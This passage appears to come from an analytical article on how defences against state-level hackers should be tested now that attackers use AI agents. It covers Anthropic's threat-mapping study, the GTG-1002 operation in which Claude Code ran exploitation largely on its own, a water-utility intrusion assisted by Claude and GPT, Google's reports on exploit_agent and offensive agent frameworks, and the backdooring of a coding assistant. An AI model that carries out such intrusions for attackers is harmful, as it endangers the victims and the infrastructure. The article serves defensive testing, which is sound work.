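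The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Technical skill was only slightly more closely related, with a correlation of 0.28 to the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

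The type of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move inside networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest-risk accounts used some techniques, including stealing credentials from the operating system and planting web shells, three to five times as often as the rest. Part of this link may come from the way the score works, because it includes the model's contribution to harm and the likely impact, and help inside a victim's network probably raises both.

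The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher also rose, from 33 per cent in the first six months of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Requests related to account discovery rose by 8.9 per cent, while those related to phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Guru and colleagues interpret these changes as a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, though they accept that better detection at Anthropic may explain part of the rise. The risk categories could also exaggerate the change, because a small rise in scores can move many accounts into a higher category.

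These findings cover only the users one company caught. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may favour attackers who used Claude heavily or took little care to hide what they were doing. A careful state group that spread harmless-looking questions across several accounts would be unlikely to appear. The labels are also out of date, as MITRE had replaced the number for Impair Defenses, the fourth row of the table, about five weeks before the study came out.

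The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to which steps attackers delegate to an AI model. They don't reliably show how often intruders in general use each technique, so they are unsuitable as weights in a coverage score.

### An operation with an ordinary number of techniques

The state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and made public in November 2025, matters more for APT testing than the study's averages. It compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and got the maximum score of 100. Yet it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

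The attackers used the model differently in this operation. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source tools for testing network security, so it could run the tools, read the results and decide what to do next. The agent exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and chose which data to collect, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. Guru and colleagues call the software around the model "scaffolding" and expect it to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and the rest.

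That prediction rests largely on one operation, and the score makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A score that rewards the model's contribution will put an operation near the top if the model did most of the work. The researchers recalculated the scores without technical skill and the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), but this doesn't test the effect of the model's contribution. A narrower conclusion holds without the score, which is that a list of GTG-1002's techniques would not have distinguished it from much less successful attackers, even though it broke into government systems.

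The scores used in product tests have the same weakness. If human operators use 30 techniques over three weeks and an agent uses the same 30 in an afternoon, a defence that detects 24 of them gets a technique coverage of 80 per cent in both cases. The defence's owner has time to read the alerts and respond to the human operators, but the agent may have left before anyone opens them.

### Whether ATT&CK needs new entries

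Anthropic concludes that ATT&CK leaves out the behaviour that makes attackers who use AI dangerous. The catalogue has a technique number for each thing GTG-1002 did, but none for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack, adapts in real time and acts on its own decisions without a person. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing techniques, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE.

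The opposing view is that AI changes the speed and cost of an attack but hardly changes what the attacker does to the victim. Google's threat intelligence team writes that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and that attackers still usually get in through stolen credentials and unpatched systems. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, says that attackers are mostly targeting known but unfixed weaknesses, only much faster and at greater scale. EclecticIQ, a threat intelligence company, finds the same pattern in reports by six companies, including Anthropic.

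MITRE's revisions mostly follow this view. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, summarises version 19's approach as a focus on behaviour instead of particular tools. One entry covers attackers who create or manipulate audio, images and video. MITRE's description, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, applies whether they edit the material by hand, generate it with AI or buy it from a service. Version 19 also adds a technique, Social Engineering, that covers manipulation through any channel, so it can include both a cloned voice on the phone and a human impostor.

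A good practical argument for this approach is that ATT&CK is meant to help defenders recognise an attack, and a command that lists user accounts leaves the same log entry whether a person or a model chose it. A victim can't see a model's reasoning, only indirect signs of it, such as dozens of failed attempts with small corrections in a few seconds. Anthropic can observe the orchestration directly because the model runs on its systems. An entry for autonomous decisions would therefore help AI companies and intelligence analysts more than it would help people who write detection rules.

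The catalogue already has at least one technique defined by automation. Automated Exfiltration (T1020) differs from other ways of sending data out mainly because a program does it without an operator. MITRE could define a technique for automated chaining in a similar way, provided the entry described signs that defenders can observe.

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The researchers were matching behaviour to the catalogue, and that method tends to leave out anything without an entry. In a fairer check, analysts would read the original accounts of a few dozen AI-run intrusions, describe in their own words what a defender would need to know, and only then look for matching entries.

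A new technique number would solve only a small part of a tester's problem. It would record that an agent had linked the steps, but not their order or the time between them, which ATT&CK doesn't record for human groups either. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's Attack Flow format is better suited. Its fourth version helps defenders turn the evidence from an incident into connected flows, according to the Center's *Blog Posts*. If investigators published such flows with a time for each step and a note of who or what chose it, a tester could reproduce an AI-run intrusion without any change to the list of techniques.

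### What version 20 added

MITRE extended the catalogue in October 2026. The release notes for version 20 list new "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques in the Enterprise domain, as well as campaigns that cover attacks on American water utilities and the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The Enterprise domain has five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than in version 19, but only some of them concern AI. Anthropic wants the catalogue to record when an agent links many actions, and an entry for using AI in one action still doesn't do that.

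The Mexican campaign is a useful case because several organisations have described it. Dragos found that the intruder at the water utility used Claude to do most of the technical work, including writing attack tools and revising them as results came in. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The models also helped the intruder move from the office network towards the industrial equipment. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that Claude identified a gateway to that equipment, read the manufacturer's documentation and drew up a list of likely passwords, which the attacker then tried.

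None of these methods is new, and Dragos emphasises that public sources document many of them well. The attacker, however, was unusual. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the American water sector's body for sharing security information, notes that the intruder had no demonstrated expertise in industrial systems but was trying to get into them within hours of entering the office network. It adds that such attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. In the wider campaign, the attackers carried out some intrusions with traditional manual methods.

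An emulation based only on this campaign's techniques would look like many older tests. To reproduce what was different about the campaign, the tester would have to give the attacker no prior knowledge of the industrial equipment and measure how quickly the attacker finds a route to it. A scripted emulation can't do this because the person who writes the script already knows the route.

### How agent-run intrusions work in practice

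Google publishes a regular report on attackers' use of AI, based partly on break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates. Mandiant didn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The reports of September and November 2026 describe a rapid change from that position, although Google sells products to defend against such attacks.

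Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* covers the September report. Its most detailed case is from the second quarter of 2026, when an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. Using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, the attacker planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Agents managed the search for vulnerable targets, fixed problems and switched between internet addresses without manual help. The campaign collected thousands of other organisations' credentials.

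State groups were less advanced at that point. One Chinese-linked espionage group used Google's Gemini model to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about it and act, but Google saw only attempts to build it. Another experimented with using several companies' models to write attack scripts and phishing messages. Google had not yet seen anyone carry out a fully autonomous series of attack steps against a real target.

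Two months later, according to Help Net Security, Google reported the first case in which attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of weaknesses, with no person involved. Its analysts had found an unprotected server that ran a program called exploit_agent. The program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, identifies the flaw that the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it against sites that haven't yet installed the update. The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

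Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes this as the first observed case of its kind. The case covers the start of an intrusion. The server also had scripts for exploring a network and planting web shells, but their presence doesn't establish that an agent ran them unaided, and a comment in a configuration file called the project a "pilot". Google itself seems not to count this as a sophisticated, fully autonomous attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company expects such attacks within three to six months of the November report, which would mean between February and May 2027.

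Other attackers use ready-made frameworks such as ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI, several of which security testers originally built for their own work. Each framework manages agents that handle different stages of an attack, from scanning to movement inside the network. They find fairly simple weaknesses, write single-use code and adjust their tactics based on the results. Kumari reports that one attacker used a modified PentAGI from late August to early October to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia. Suspected Chinese espionage groups are among those experimenting with such tools, and Google found evidence that one was building its own framework.

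These frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity", in Google's words. They generate a lot of network traffic and leave recognisable marks in their code, which makes them easier to detect. AI attackers also set off thousands of alerts in the laboratory tests. But investigators find noisy intruders more easily than quiet ones, so any state group already running a quiet agent would be less likely to appear in Google's report.

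### Fast attackers and tests modelled on quiet groups

A test that gives an AI attacker the role of a stealthy state group can therefore measure the wrong thing. The agent will probably move quickly and noisily regardless of its prompt, so catching it shows only that a defence can cope with the agent-run intrusions of 2026. The defence might still miss an intruder who logs in twice a month with a valid password, because such an intruder leaves so few records that false alerts would far outnumber the true ones, as in the earlier base-rate example.

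The reverse mistake is also possible. A slow emulation based on a group's older record gives defenders plenty of time, so a team that reads its alerts every morning may pass. The same team would have missed the entire six-hour credential theft if the theft had started in the evening.

One test can't cover both cases. There is also a third case between them, in which people run the operation quietly and use AI for particular tasks. The suspected North Korean cluster that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE worked in roughly this way during attacks on cryptocurrency companies in 2026. It used AI-generated photographs for fake recruiters who approached employees. Once inside, it changed the settings of a company's AI coding assistant so that starting the assistant would install a backdoor. It also named its access tokens after Microsoft's Copilot, which Help Net Security describes as a way to blend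 in.

| Version of the test | Who runs the attack | Pace | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Operators who follow the group's record | Weeks, with few actions | The defence can find rare, ordinary-looking activity |
| Fast | AI agents that link the stages themselves | Hours, on several machines at once | The defence can respond before the attack is over |
| Mixed | Operators who use AI for new code and lures | Days or weeks | The defence doesn't depend on known tools |

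The published score should keep the three results separate. If they were averaged, a defence could make up for missing the quiet intruder by stopping a noisy agent, although the quiet intruder is what most organisations fear from an APT. An organisation with a limited budget should choose which version of the test to run first according to who is likely to attack it. A government ministry would probably start with the quiet version, and a company with many public websites would probably start with the fast one.

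In the fast version, a product may pass by recognising the marks that current frameworks leave in their code, the same problem that Mimikatz causes in older tests. Google has already released detection rules for ARTEX. Running a second framework that the product's rules don't cover would show how much of the result depends on recognising the framework.

Attackers who use AI may also soon get better at concealment. Google expects this as frameworks and models improve, and the credential thieves of the second quarter already hid some of their activity by operating from the victim's own cloud, so their traffic came from legitimate addresses. Testers can track concealment by keeping one detector and one network unchanged, running each new version of a framework against them, and recording the number of alerts per completed attack step. If that number falls while the attacker still completes the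 attack, testers can no longer assume that AI attackers are noisy, and test results that relied on that assumption are out of date.
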